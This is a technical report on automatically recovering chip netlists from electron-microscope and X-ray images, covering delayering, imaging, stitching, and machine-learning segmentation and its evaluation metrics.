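# Automated reconstruction of chip netlists from X-ray and electron-microscope images

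## Chips, netlists and the reasons for recovering them

Netlist recovery means reconstructing a chip's circuit from images of the finished chip. Analysts image the transistors and wiring, usually with an electron microscope, and work out which logic gates the chip contains and how the wires connect them. The resulting list of gates and connections is called a netlist. Netlist recovery is part of the wider field of hardware reverse engineering. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) surveys 187 papers from that field, going back to 1986. Early practitioners traced circuits by hand on printed images. Software now does much of the recognition, but people still have to correct its output.

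### Transistors, cells and wires

The working part of a chip is the die, a thin piece of silicon that carries the circuit. A package of plastic, metal or ceramic protects it and links it to the circuit board. In the silicon at the bottom of the circuit lie the transistors, anywhere from hundreds of thousands to billions of them. A transistor in a digital chip works as a switch: the voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls whether current can flow between the other two. An n-type transistor conducts when that voltage is high, a p-type transistor when it is low. (The word "gate" has a second meaning in this field. A logic gate is a small circuit of several transistors that computes a function such as AND or OR.)

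Designers usually assemble digital chips from a library of standard cells, ready-made layouts that each act as a logic gate or store a bit, instead of drawing each transistor. The cells in a library have the same height, so design software can place them side by side in rows. The same few shapes recur all over the die, which makes recovery much easier because a program that has the pattern of one cell can search the images for every other copy.

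The metal layers sit above the transistors. They are levels of wiring separated by insulating material, and short vertical connections called vias join each layer to the next. The wiring gets coarser towards the top. Engineers measure this by pitch, the distance from the start of one wire to the start of its neighbour. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2017 + ISSCC 2018* gives the pitches for all thirteen metal layers of Intel's 10 nm process. The lowest five have pitches of 36 to 44 nm, and the next six increase from 52 to 160 nm. The twelfth has a pitch of 1,080 nm, and the top layer has a pitch of 11 micrometres, about three hundred times the finest. The thick upper wires carry power and long-distance signals, while the thin lower ones link neighbouring cells. A wire takes up roughly half the pitch, so the narrowest are about 18 nm wide, far too small for a light microscope.

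Later chips have more layers. Intel 7 has 17 and its successor Intel 4 has 18, according to WikiChip Fuse's *A Look At Intel 4 Process Technology*. The newest generation, Intel's 18A process, also moves the coarse metal and the power wiring to the back of the die, where tiny vias through the silicon connect them to the transistors in each standard cell (Intel, 2026). The transistors then sit between two stacks of wiring, so an inspector who approaches from the back has wiring as well as silicon in the way.

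Names such as "10 nm" and "7 nm" refer to manufacturing generations, or nodes, and are a poor guide to what an imaging method has to resolve. The metal pitch is the figure to use when judging a claim about imaging. Moore traces how the names lost their meaning in *The Node Is Nonsense*. For a long time, a transistor's gate length and half the metal pitch were nearly equal, and the node was named after that length. The two began to diverge in the mid-1990s. Transistors of the 130 nm node had 70 nm gates. When Intel introduced fin-shaped transistors at 22 nm in 2011, the gates were 26 nm long, half the metal pitch was 40 nm and the fins were 8 nm wide. An industry roadmap that Moore cites gives the 5 nm node a metal pitch of 36 nm, which is also the finest pitch in Intel's 10 nm process.

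### One gate in three forms

A two-input NAND gate, one of the simplest standard cells, has inputs A and B and an output Y. The output is low only when both inputs are high.

In a typical layout, the gate has two horizontal strips of treated silicon, one for p-type transistors near the supply rail and one for n-type transistors near the ground rail. Two narrow vertical lines of polysilicon, one for each input, cross both strips. Each of the four crossings forms a transistor. Small pieces of metal connect the strips to the rails and to the output.

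The same gate can also take the form of a list of transistors. SkyWater PDK (2020), an openly published design kit for a 130 nm process, contains such a list for its smallest two-input NAND cell. Without the dimensions, it comes to this:

| Transistor | Input that switches it | What it connects |
|---|---|---|
| p-type | A | supply and Y |
| p-type | B | supply and Y |
| n-type | A | Y and an internal point |
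| n-type | B | the internal point and ground |

The two p-type transistors stand in parallel, so a low voltage on either input is enough to connect Y to the supply. The n-type pair forms a chain, which links Y to ground only when both inputs are high. The function of the gate follows from the connections alone. (The file also records a gate length of 150 nm for the n-type transistors, another number that differs from the name of the node.)

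In a gate-level netlist all of this shrinks to one line, which might read:

`nand2 U7 (.A(n12), .B(n31), .Y(n45));`

Here U7 labels this copy of the cell, and n12, n31 and n45 label wires. Any other line that mentions n45 describes a gate connected to the same wire. The example line doesn't include the cell's position, its size or what its transistors look like.

### Image, layout, netlist and function

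Accounts of chip inspection often fail to distinguish between images, layouts and netlists. An image records only the brightness at each point and does not identify which areas are wire and which are insulation. To turn images into a layout, a person or a program has to decide where every wire, via and transistor begins and ends. The layout is a set of geometric shapes for each layer, the same kind of drawing that a designer sends to the factory. A netlist lists the gates and the connections between them, without the geometry.

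Working out what the circuit does is a separate task. *Highway to HAL* (2019), which introduced an open-source program for studying netlists, places all analysis of function after the netlist is complete. A newly extracted netlist lacks the designers' names for its parts and the division into modules such as adders and registers. Karadağ and colleagues describe four steps for understanding it. The analyst sorts the gates into groups, identifies what each group computes, reconstructs the algorithm that the groups carry out together, and interprets that algorithm in the setting where the chip operates. Most published methods address the first two steps. For the last, the survey found only manual work by experts.

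How much work an inspector must do depends on which of the designer's files are available. With the layout file, comparing its shapes with the chip's may be enough. With only the netlist, the inspector must recover a netlist from the chip to compare with it. With neither, the inspector must work out what an unfamiliar circuit does and judge whether any of it is malicious, which is much harder. Someone copying a chip, however, can reproduce its layout without understanding it.

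### Why anyone would look inside a chip

Experts can vouch for a program by reviewing it and publishing its hash, a short string computed from the file that changes if even one character of the file changes. Users then check that their own copy has the same hash just before they run it. *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?*, from bunnie studios, points out that chips have no equivalent check. The chip also computes the hash, so a malicious chip could forge the result and make bad code look good. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, had already shown how to plant a Trojan in a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, so that it reinserted itself into every new version of the compiler and left no trace in the source code. He warned that such bugs become harder to detect at lower levels, and that a well-made one would be almost impossible to find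 in microcode, the instructions built into a processor, which is still a level above the circuit itself.

A buyer has reason to worry about tampering even when the designer and the factory are honest. bunnie studios lists couriers, customs officials and warehouse workers among those who can tamper with a device on its way to the user. It also describes a cheaper method, which is to buy a product, alter it and return it to the shop for the next customer. Huang, in *Archive for the ‘Ponderings’ Category*, concludes that a useful inspection method has to work on chips already in finished products. Most methods in use today don't meet this requirement.

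Governments worry about sabotage. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that moving chip manufacture overseas could expose critical military circuits to tampering that no existing test could detect. According to Defense Industry Daily's *Secure Semiconductors*, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, then awarded research contracts in 2007 and followed them with a second program, IRIS, which sought ways to derive a chip's function and determine whether anyone had maliciously modified it.

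Parties to an international agreement could face the same problem with each other's hardware. Some proposals for verifying compliance with AI rules rely on functions built into AI chips, such as logging what the chips compute. Such a log is of little use if the chip's owner or maker has built in a way to bypass it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore suggests that inspectors examine the designs and confirm that a few randomly selected chips follow them. One part of that task is deciding whether a scanned layout matches the code that describes the hardware, which Baker, Kulp and colleagues list as an open research problem in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

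Destructive methods are useful when inspectors pick chips at random, but they can easily miss bad chips that are rare. If a fraction *f* of a large stock of chips is bad and inspectors take apart *n* of them at random, the chance that they find no bad chip is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With thirty samples, that chance is about 4 percent if one chip in ten is bad, and about 97 percent if one in a thousand is. Sampling is therefore unlikely to catch a cheat who needs to alter only a few chips, or who can swap chips after the inspectors leave. To verify a particular chip and still use it, inspectors need a method that leaves it working.

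Most existing practice has more modest aims. Firms and agencies recover circuits to verify that a manufactured chip follows its design, to search for hardware Trojans (malicious changes to the circuit), and to find counterfeits and security flaws. Patent owners examine rivals' chips for evidence of infringement. Others want to copy a design or extract its secrets. Several of these jobs need only part of the die, and *Hardware Reverse Engineering* (2019) notes that an analyst can pick out a region of interest and ignore the rest. A search for a hidden change must cover the whole die if the change could be anywhere. Only well-funded organisations can do this work, because the equipment for preparation and imaging costs millions of dollars. Karadağ and colleagues find that practical use is concentrated in national security and supply-chain assurance.

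### How recovery proceeds

The usual route from chip to netlist has five stages:

1. **Preparation.** Analysts take the die out of its package, often cut through one sample to measure its layers, and then strip the layers from another die one at a time.
2. **Imaging.** A scanning electron microscope records each exposed layer as a grid of small, overlapping pictures.
3. **Stitching and stacking.** Software joins the pictures of each layer into one large mosaic and aligns the mosaics with one another.
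4. **Segmentation.** A program labels each pixel as wire, via, transistor part or background.
5. **Netlist extraction.** Another program identifies the gates and follows the wires and vias between them.

*CRESS* (2026) describes the same sequence, from a first photograph of the bare die to a flat netlist, which has no division into modules. A speck of dust or uneven polishing can hide a wire in the image, and that wire may then be missing from the netlist. Karadağ and colleagues report that a perfect result takes several samples of the same chip, because a removed layer cannot be put back.

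Analysts can image a chip with electrons, X-rays or infrared light. Electrons resolve very fine detail but penetrate only a short way, so analysts must expose each layer before imaging it. X-rays pass through the whole die and can map buried wiring in three dimensions. The finest X-ray maps come from ptychography, which computes an image from many overlapping diffraction patterns. Infrared light passes through silicon and leaves the chip in working order, but its wavelength, about a micrometre, is far larger than the width of the finest wires.

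The central question is whether recovery can become fast, cheap and harmless to the chip at the same time, and how much AI could help. An inspector checking the hardware that another party actually runs needs all three, because that party may have thousands of chips and will want them back in service. bunnie studios estimated that even a proof of concept for non-destructive inspection would take a couple of years and tens of millions of dollars. Published research also lags behind current chips. The studies in the survey by Karadağ and colleagues mostly concern nodes from 180 to 28 nm, which entered production between 1999 and 2010. Only four cover fin-shaped transistors, and none covers the gate-all-around transistors that came next, which Intel now manufactures in high volume.

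## Removing a chip layer by layer and imaging it with electrons

An electron microscope can image only exposed layers, so recovering a whole circuit this way destroys the chip. Image quality depends on how cleanly each layer comes off.

### Opening the package and measuring the layers

Most packages are plastic, and laboratories usually dissolve them in acid. Papers surveyed by Karadağ and colleagues give suitable mixtures and temperatures. Some packages have a cover that comes off mechanically, and a milling machine can cut away a metal lid that covers several dies. None of the papers in the survey describes how to open a ceramic package.

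Analysts often cut a cross-section through one sample, which shows how thick each layer is and what it is made of. According to *CRESS*, they can sometimes also identify the process that made the chip if they have a database of manufacturing processes.

The thickness of each layer and the size of its features guide the choice of removal method. In *A Sample Preparation Workflow for Delayering a 45 nm Node*, Patel, Baur and colleagues (2021) took apart a small module on a chip with 24 layers, including eleven metal layers and ten via layers. The top metal layer was 2,225 nm thick and had no feature smaller than 4,000 nm. The polysilicon layer, which forms the transistors' gates, was 65 nm thick and had features of 40 nm. A method rough enough to remove the top layer quickly would have destroyed the polysilicon.

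### Taking the layers off

Wet etching uses a liquid that dissolves one material but not others. It is cheap, but most of these liquids etch in all directions, so they also eat into the die from the sides and can destroy wiring near its edges.

Polishing grinds the die against a rotating pad with a fine abrasive. It leaves a flat surface as long as the die lies almost exactly parallel to the pad. The lowest copper layers in the 45 nm chip were 136 to 175 nm thick, so on a die one centimetre wide, a tilt of about one part in 70,000 would be enough to grind through the thinnest of them.

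Dry etching uses gas, plasma or ions. In reactive ion etching, a chemical reaction removes most of the material. Ion milling is mainly physical, with fast ions knocking atoms out of the surface.

Patel and colleagues needed nearly all of these methods for one module. They ground down the top metal with a diamond film and polished the upper copper layers with a suspension of 50 nm silica particles. Particles of that size caused trouble in the bottom four metal layers, where the smallest features measured 70 to 100 nm. The soft copper smeared between neighbouring wires and formed bridges that look like real connections in an image. They reduced the smearing with a slurry containing an additive that balances the removal of copper and insulation. In most of the via layers, they dissolved the copper with ferric chloride. A thin tantalum-based film beneath the copper kept the liquid out of the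 next layer, and the vias showed up as empty holes.

For the lowest via layer and the transistors, they worked from the back with a plasma focused ion beam, a narrow beam of xenon ions that mills away material. Each step removed about 50 nm over an area of 50,000 square micrometres and took 10 to 15 minutes. A square centimetre is 2,000 times larger, so one step would take two to three weeks at the same rate.

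Douglass and Godin (2023), in *Whole-Chip Delayering for Failure Analysis and Quality Assurance*, therefore call focused beams impractical for a whole chip. They work for Denton Vacuum, which sells an alternative that etches the entire die at once with a beam of argon ions 5 to 20 cm wide. Each etching step takes between a few minutes and a few tens of minutes. Ion etch rates differ between materials by about a factor of two, while chemical etch rates can differ by several orders of magnitude. Tilting the die can remove even the smaller difference. In a test on films of aluminium and silicon dioxide, the two rates matched at an angle of about 70 degrees. The layout of a real chip can change the relative rates, so operators have to tune the process for each kind of chip and each factory.

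A laser can also shorten the work. In *Rapid Chip Reverse Engineering Using Laser, FIB, and SEM*, Maniscalco, Choi and colleagues removed most of the material with femtosecond pulses, which heat the surroundings very little, and used an ion beam only for the final polish. They describe the laser as orders of magnitude faster than an ion beam. Their examples are a staircase cut to several depths in a test chip and individual exposed metal layers, so they don't show how even the result would be across a whole die. The same caution applies to commercial tools for the newest nodes. Thermo Fisher Scientific offers plasma-beam delayering for 7 and 5 nm logic chips and illustrates it with an area of 200 by 200 micrometres, or 1/2,500 of a square centimetre.

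### Knowing when to stop

The operator has to mill far enough to expose the layer of interest but stop before destroying it. The simplest check is to pause milling and inspect the surface. Even an ordinary light microscope helps, because the colour of a thin insulating film depends on its thickness.

Automatic methods analyse the material as they remove it. In the machine that Douglass and Godin describe, a mass spectrometer collects atoms from the surface. The copper signal rises at each metal layer and falls between layers. On a chip with seven copper layers, an operator can program the machine to stop at the third rise, which marks the fifth layer counted from the transistors. The silicon signal is unreliable because silicon ions have the same mass as the nitrogen molecules left over in the chamber.

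### The 10 nm demonstration

Delayering from the front starts with the coarsest wiring and ends with the finest. Any unevenness passes down from layer to layer and is worst at the bottom, where it does the most harm. Several laboratories therefore work from the back of the die. Puschner, Moos and colleagues, in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, milled away the silicon behind the circuits of four chips and etched off the remainder with choline hydroxide. They needed only the layer that contains the standard cells, so they could leave the wiring in place. *Backside Delayering of Integrated Circuits for Digital Forensic Analysis* (van der Biezen, Fukami and colleagues, 2026), a conference poster from the Dutch and Swedish national forensic institutes, addresses the difficulties of the method.

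*Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits* (DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to entire chips of a much newer generation. Most of the team works for Varioscale, which makes delayering equipment. Much of the research took place under RAVEN (Rapid Analysis of Various Emerging Nanoelectronics), a program of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The project aimed to fully analyze 10 nm chips with a new argon-ion tool, a multi-beam electron microscope and purpose-built software.

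The team first ground down the silicon under the circuit, which is typically several hundred micrometres thick, to less than 5 micrometres. They then examined the back of the die by voltage contrast, an electron-microscope technique that shows differences in electrical potential as differences in brightness. The images show where the silicon has n-type and p-type doping (added impurities that set its electrical behaviour), which helps to tell the two types of transistor apart and to identify the power and ground wires deeper in the chip. This has to be done before the next step, which removes the silicon.

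That step uses xenon difluoride, a gas that etches silicon quickly but barely etches silicon dioxide. It stops at the shallow trench isolation, the insulating material between the transistors, but it also removes the transistors' fins, which are made of silicon. Patel and colleagues had used the same gas on their 45 nm chip without losing the transistors, because a buried oxide film shielded them. The 10 nm chip had no such protection, so imaging its fins would require another method.

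From there on, the team milled with argon ions at energies of up to 5,000 electronvolts, in a beam about 200 micrometres wide that scanned across the die. On its own, the beam would remove copper and silicon oxide at different rates and leave a rough surface, so the team let water vapour into the chamber. The water clings to the surface and slows the removal of each material by a different amount, so the rates become about equal. The vapour entered through a wide outlet instead of the usual fine needle, to reach a large area evenly.

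The operators decided when to stop by measuring the ultraviolet light emitted by atoms that the ions knocked loose. The wavelength of this light depends on the material. One detector measured light from silicon oxide at 250 nm and another measured light from copper and tungsten at 325 nm, so the operators knew they had reached metal when the second signal rose. The lowest wiring layer, metal 0, is easy to stop at because it is a dense pattern of tungsten, a heavy element. Seen from the back, the copper vias and the copper wires of metal 1 and metal 2 lie below it.

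After each step, a multi-beam electron microscope imaged the exposed layer. Its resolution was only just adequate for features this small, but single vias in the memory cells were clearly visible, and the images of successive layers were good enough to stack. In metal 2, the wires were intact but varied in brightness along their length. DiBattista and colleagues think this variation makes the wires difficult or even impossible for conventional algorithms to recognize, and report that early attempts with AI in RAVEN looked more promising.

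The milling also failed over the chip's decoupling capacitors, which store charge to steady the supply voltage. Positive charge from the ion beam collected there and slowed the milling, so remnants of the transistor gates still covered these areas when the vias around them were already clean. The team has since added an electron flood gun, which should neutralise the charge, but shows no results with it.

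The article shows images of the lowest layers, mainly from one block of memory, and says the process can continue through the rest of the stack. It doesn't report the time per layer, an error count or a netlist. It is good evidence that laboratories can delayer a whole 10 nm die, but much weaker evidence that they can recover its circuit. Working from the back may help less with chips that have power wiring there, such as those made on Intel's 18A process.

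### What the microscope records

A scanning electron microscope moves a focused beam across the sample, pausing at each point while a detector collects electrons. The length of each pause is called the dwell time, and the number of electrons collected sets the brightness of one pixel.

The microscope can form images from two kinds of electrons. Secondary electrons are slow electrons that the beam knocks out of the sample's surface, so they show its relief. Backscattered electrons are beam electrons that bounce back from deeper in the sample. Heavier atoms scatter more of them back, so metal looks bright against the insulation. Karadağ and colleagues find that researchers prefer backscattered electrons for metal layers and secondary electrons for transistor gates.

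James, of the chip-analysis firm TechInsights, explains that images from backscattered electrons are often easier to interpret and less affected by surface damage and dirt. But they need a stronger beam, a higher voltage and longer dwell times, which makes them slower to record and less sharp. Images from secondary electrons are faster to record and sharper, but they make the debris that preparation leaves between the wires more visible.

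A higher voltage also drives the beam deeper. When Douglass and Godin imaged an exposed area at 8 kilovolts, the picture showed the sixth metal layer, and at 12 kilovolts the same area also showed the fifth. Seeing a deeper layer can be useful, but it can also mislead a program that assumes everything in the picture is on one level. Patel and colleagues had this problem with their lowest via layer. Secondary electrons gave too little contrast between the via holes and the insulation, and the backscattered image also showed the tungsten contacts underneath. They could image the layer only from the back.

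Insulating residue also charges up under the beam and distorts the image. In the four chips that Puschner and colleagues examined, dust and debris affected 161 of 3.4 million cells and produced false alarms about tampering. That is a tiny share, but an inspector looking for a handful of altered cells has to follow up each alarm.

### Joining the tiles

The number of overlapping tiles needed to image a layer depends on the layer's area and the pixel size, so estimates vary. *CRESS* gives up to 1,000 images per layer, while James gives tens of thousands. In the RAVEN-funded paper *Fast, Full Chip Image Stitching of Nanoscale Integrated Circuits*, Zhang, van der Wal and colleagues give a million for one square centimetre at 4 nm per pixel.

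James derives the required pixel size from the dimensions of the wiring. A program needs at least 5 to 10 pixels across a feature to recognise it reliably. In a Samsung phone processor he cites, the lower metal layers have a pitch of 36 nm, with 6 nm gaps between the wires, so the pixels must be 1 nm. Neighbouring tiles must then line up to within 3 nm, or the mosaic may join a wire to the wrong one in the next tile.

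The stage that moves the sample is not nearly that precise, so software has to find each tile's true position by matching what two neighbouring tiles show in their overlap. This works well with ordinary photographs, but the overlap between two chip tiles may contain only evenly spaced parallel wires. The tiles then seem to fit equally well if one of them is shifted by one wire spacing. The resulting image looks flawless but joins every wire in the overlap to the wrong wire in the next tile.

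To deal with this, Zhang and colleagues' software first raises the contrast in the overlap to reveal faint polishing scratches, which, unlike wires, do not repeat. It then picks landmarks from all parts of the overlap, because picking only the strongest ones would favour repeated structures and patches of dirt.

Comparing more than two tiles exposes many of the remaining errors. Where four tiles meet at a corner, the shifts measured across the four seams must cancel out as one goes round the corner. If one seam has slipped by a wire, they do not. The software uses this redundancy across hundreds or thousands of images, in a calculation known as bundle adjustment. It chooses the positions *x* of all tiles so as to minimise

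`Σ w(a,b) · |R(a,b)·x(a) − x(b) − t(a,b)|² + β · Σ |x(i) − s(i)|²`

In the first sum, R and t are the rotation and shift that the software measured between two overlapping tiles a and b. The weight w is the number of matched landmarks, so doubtful seams with few matches count for less. The second sum ties the mosaic to reference points s whose positions are known, and β sets how strongly it does so.

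A multi-beam microscope allows one more check. It records many small images at once, so all the seams between two of its large fields should show the same shift. The software finds the shift shared by most of the seams and corrects the seams that differ. If there is no majority, it leaves the images out and requests a new scan. The request must come before the next milling step removes the layer, which is a good reason to process the images as they arrive, as this system does.

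Wider overlaps make matching more reliable but require more scanning time and computation. James reports times for a mosaic of 567 tiles, each 16,384 pixels on a side, with 500-pixel overlaps. Matching the seams took 33 hours on an ordinary processor, about 3 hours on a graphics processor and 17 minutes on a cloud service that ran thousands of calculations in parallel. At 1 nm per pixel, such a mosaic covers only about 0.15 square millimetres. The calculation splits easily into independent parts, so more computing power can solve the problem of slow matching.

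### Stacking the layers

The finished mosaics must then line up precisely, because a via counts as a connection only if it meets a wire above and a wire below. Software marks matching points in neighbouring layers and warps one image until the points coincide. At a wire pitch of 36 nm, an alignment error of 18 nm is enough to make it unclear which of two wires a via touches.

Small distortions from stitching make alignment harder. Puschner and colleagues found that one of their mosaics was slightly trapezoidal, so shifting, rotating and scaling could not fit it to the design file. Images taken from the back of a chip are mirror images of those taken from the front. This matters when the layers come from different samples, as they did for Patel and colleagues, who opened some dies from the front and others from the back. Karadağ and colleagues found studies that use deep learning to align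 the stack or detect stitching errors, but none that use it for the stitching itself.

### How long one layer takes

The time needed to scan a layer with a single beam follows from three numbers:

time = (area / pixel size²) × dwell time

Halving the pixel size quadruples the imaging time. A typical estimate from 2019 assumed a dwell time of 1.5 microseconds per pixel. At that rate, imaging one square centimetre takes about three days with 24.4 nm pixels and more than 17 days with 10 nm pixels, not counting overlaps or stage movement.

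Microscopes that scan with many beams at once are faster. ZEISS states that its 91-beam MultiSEM 706 images a square centimetre in about three hours with 3.5 nm pixels. That is about 760 million pixels a second. The table applies the formula to four pixel sizes, and its last column assumes that the instrument maintains this rate at each of them.

| Pixel size | Pixels per square centimetre | One beam, 1.5 microseconds per pixel | 91 beams at the ZEISS rate |
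|---|---|---|---|
| 24.4 nm | 0.17 trillion | 2.9 days | 4 minutes |
| 10 nm | 1 trillion | 17 days | 22 minutes |
| 3.5 nm | 8.2 trillion | 142 days | 3 hours |
| 1 nm | 100 trillion | 4.8 years | 37 hours |

At 3.5 nm the instrument is more than a thousand times faster than the single beam. Using 91 beams makes it 91 times faster, and the rest of the gain comes from spending less time on each pixel. ZEISS gives a minimum dwell time of 12.5 nanoseconds and reports that the microscope imaged a 132 by 114 micrometre area of a delayered chip in 1.5 seconds.

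The 37-hour estimate in the last row is optimistic. The MultiSEM was already near its resolution limit on the 10 nm chip, so smaller pixels would add little detail. It also detects secondary electrons, which make surface debris more visible, whereas most researchers prefer backscattered electrons for imaging metal. If wires and vias need different settings, as in the TechInsights workflow, each region must be scanned twice. Smaller pixels also need more storage, and a square centimetre imaged with 1 nm pixels takes up 100 terabytes at one byte per pixel.

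Laboratories without such an instrument are far slower. Puschner and colleagues took 23 to 53 hours to image a single layer of each of their four chips, which had areas of only 1 to 2 square millimetres. At those rates, a square centimetre would take 52 to 210 days.

In *A 331-Beam Scanning Electron Microscope*, Nickell and Zeidler (2019) extended the ZEISS design by exchanging only a few parts. They recorded 1.7 billion pixels of a delayered graphics processor in 0.6 seconds, at 5 nm per pixel. If moving the stage between fields took no time, imaging a square centimetre at that rate would take about 24 minutes. But even the 91-beam version cost seven figures in 2019.

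## Recognising wires and gates with machine learning

Once the mosaics are aligned, software has to outline the wires and find the vias on the metal layers. On the lowest layers, which are the polysilicon and the doped silicon under it, the software has to identify the standard cells or, failing that, the individual transistors. Wires can take almost any route, so a program has to trace each one separately, whereas a circuit's cells may repeat only a few dozen shapes.

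### Thresholds and templates

The simplest way to find wires is thresholding. Metal looks bright and insulation dark, so a program labels every pixel above a certain brightness as metal. To choose the threshold, it makes a histogram of pixel brightness. Ideally each material produces its own peak, and the threshold goes in the dip between two peaks.

Noise can hide one of the peaks in an image's histogram. In *Histogram-based Auto Segmentation*, Wilson, Asadizanjani and colleagues (2020) examined a smart-card chip whose polysilicon image contained three materials but had only two visible peaks in its histogram. The third peak appeared after they evened out the brightness within small blocks and merged similar neighbours. Their program then cuts the histogram at its lowest points and needs no training. It handled the metal layer easily, but in the doped layer it put some brighter patches of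 the same material in a separate class. Polysilicon was the hardest because noise made separate shapes run together, which can change the function of the whole circuit. Wilson and colleagues therefore prefer a program that splits shapes too readily to one that merges them.

Other classical methods detect edges, where the brightness changes abruptly, or differences in texture. Some also use design rules, such as the permitted width and spacing of wires. Researchers still develop such methods, as in *Expert Knowledge-based Segmentation Algorithm for IC Layout SEM Images* (Lippmann, Mutter and Sigl, 2024). Most of these methods have settings that someone must adjust for each new set of images.

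Template matching is the established classical method for recognising standard cells. The program slides a reference picture of a cell across the image, calculates how similar the two are at each position, and reports a match where the similarity is high enough. This requires a library of reference pictures, and chip companies rarely release theirs. Without one, an analyst had to pick out the different cells by eye.

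### Finding cells without a library

Software can also build the library from the images by looking for patterns that repeat. An early attempt, by Wilson, Acharya and colleagues (2019), in *A Novel Approach to Unsupervised Automated Extraction of Standard Cell Library*, relied on fixed rules about how the contacts are spaced. (Contacts are the small plugs that connect the transistors to the wiring above.) Zhu, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Genetic Algorithm-Assisted Golden-Free Standard Cell Library Extraction from SEM Images*, replaced most of these rules with a search. It also uses only the contact layer and has four steps:

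1. The program finds the evenly spaced supply rails and cuts the image into strips, each one cell high.
2. It divides each strip into columns of pixels and gives each distinct column a short code. Nearly identical columns share a code, and 100 to 130 codes are enough for a whole layout. Each strip thus becomes a string of characters.
3. A genetic algorithm looks for sequences that recur in the strings. It starts with random pieces, keeps the frequent ones, and then repeatedly merges, splits, lengthens or shortens them.
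4. The program joins fragments that regularly occur side by side, since they probably belong to the same cell.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on layouts of two encryption circuits, AES and DES, each in a 90 nm and a 32 nm version. It found every cell type in both AES layouts, 36 in one and 41 in the other. In the DES layouts, where some cells are mirrored or inverted, it found 34 of 37 types in one and 35 of 40 in the other. The earlier rule-based method had found between 43 and 78 percent of the types.

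Of the eight types that the new method missed, three were buffers that look like combinations of inverters. The other five occurred only once in the layout, so there was no repetition to detect. This is a serious weakness when searching for Trojans, because an added cell may well be unique. The layouts also came from a teaching design kit, and Zhu and colleagues leave the effect of imaging noise to future work. Even a complete library found this way contains only shapes, so someone still has to work out what each cell computes.

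### From fixed rules to trained networks

Researchers first used machine learning in this field in 2018. According to *SAMSEM* (Gehrmann, Ricker and colleagues, 2026), one group applied a clustering method and a simple classifier to metal lines that year, and another group introduced the first deep neural network.

Most of the networks are convolutional. They pass an image through many layers of small filters that each respond to a local pattern, such as an edge. Later layers combine these responses into larger patterns. Training adjusts the filters until the network's output matches a set of labelled examples.

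U-Net, originally developed for biomedical images, is a popular design. Its first half shrinks the image in steps, so that each remaining point summarises a larger area. The second half enlarges the result back to full size. Direct links between the two halves carry fine detail that would otherwise be lost. The network gives each pixel a probability of being metal, and the program usually counts pixels above 0.5 as metal.

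### Why pixel accuracy is a poor measure

Researchers usually score such a program by counting pixels. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels labelled correctly. Intersection over union (IoU) compares the program's mask with the correct one by dividing the number of pixels that both mark as metal by the number that at least one marks. The Dice score is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two masks' areas. None of these scores measures whether the right wires are connected.

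An image 200 pixels on each side might show ten vertical wires, each 10 pixels wide and 10 pixels apart. If a program outlines every wire perfectly but adds a bridge 4 pixels thick across one of the gaps, only 40 of the 40,000 pixels are wrong, but two wires are shorted together. A program that draws every wire one pixel too wide gets more pixels wrong but every connection right.

| Result | Wrong pixels | Pixel accuracy | IoU | Electrical errors |
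|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bridge between two wires | 40 | 99.9% | 0.998 | 1 short |
| Every wire one pixel too wide | 2,000 | 95.0% | 0.909 | none |

Both pixel measures favour the program that changed the circuit.

In 2018 Trindade and colleagues proposed counting electrically significant differences, or ESD errors. There are four kinds:

- an open, where the program breaks a wire that is whole;
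- a short, where it joins two wires that are separate;
- a false positive, where it marks a wire that does not exist;
- a false negative, where it misses a wire.

Gehrmann and colleagues calculate an error rate by dividing the number of ESD errors by the number of metal lines. In the example, the bridge gives one error in ten lines, or 10 percent, and the widened wires give zero. Karadağ and colleagues found that few papers use this measure, so many published scores are of little help in judging whether a recovered circuit would be correct.

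### Scarce labels and unfamiliar chips

To train a network in the usual way, someone must first mark the wires or cells in many images, which is slow and prone to mistakes. In a few places, the annotators for *SAMSEM* could not tell whether two wires touched. The design files would have settled the question, but the researchers did not have them for any of the chips.

Labelled images are also hard to share, because they reveal the design. Gehrmann and colleagues published their software and trained models but withheld the images of 13 of their 14 chips, citing copyright, licence terms and the risk of legal action. To avoid this problem, Karadağ and colleagues propose that researchers manufacture open-source designs with openly published design kits, prepare and image the chips in several ways, and release the images with the correct layouts.

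The shortage matters more because a network that works on one chip often fails on the next, a problem known as domain shift. Wire shapes and materials differ between process nodes and even between layers of one chip. Sample preparation and microscope settings alter the brightness, contrast, magnification and noise. When Gehrmann and colleagues trained a U-Net on images from seven chips, its ESD error rate was 4.44 percent on other images of the same chips and 44.90 percent on images of seven chips not used in training. Most earlier studies could not have detected such an increase, since they often tested on a single layer of a single chip.

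Laboratories have usually dealt with this by labelling some images from every layer of every new chip and retraining. An inspector checking many kinds of chip would have to do a good deal of extra manual work for each one.

### Synthetic images and unlabelled data

A layout file can supply labels without manual work. A program adds the texture and noise of a microscope image to the shapes in the file, which already give the correct label of every pixel. But outsiders seldom have layout files.

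In *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation*, Lee, Wilson and colleagues (2026) started with 505 small images of a smart-card chip and masks made by an automatic labelling program. They trained one generative network to generate new masks and a second to turn masks into realistic microscope images. The first network failed when trained on 10 examples, produced masks with little variety from 50, and captured more complex structure from about 300. Together the two networks produced 5,000 labelled images.

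A U-Net trained only on these synthetic images reached an IoU of 0.918 on real ones, against 0.904 for the same network trained on 350 real images. This is weaker evidence for synthetic data than it looks. Both networks went through their training images 20 times, so the one with 5,000 images adjusted its filters about thirteen times as often. The correct masks for the test also came from the automatic program, which was 99 percent accurate on metal but only 86 percent on polysilicon. Lee and colleagues did not count shorts or opens, and they tested only one chip, imaged with one set of microscope settings. The result shows that synthetic images can replace real ones in training when the chip stays the same, but not whether they help with a different chip.

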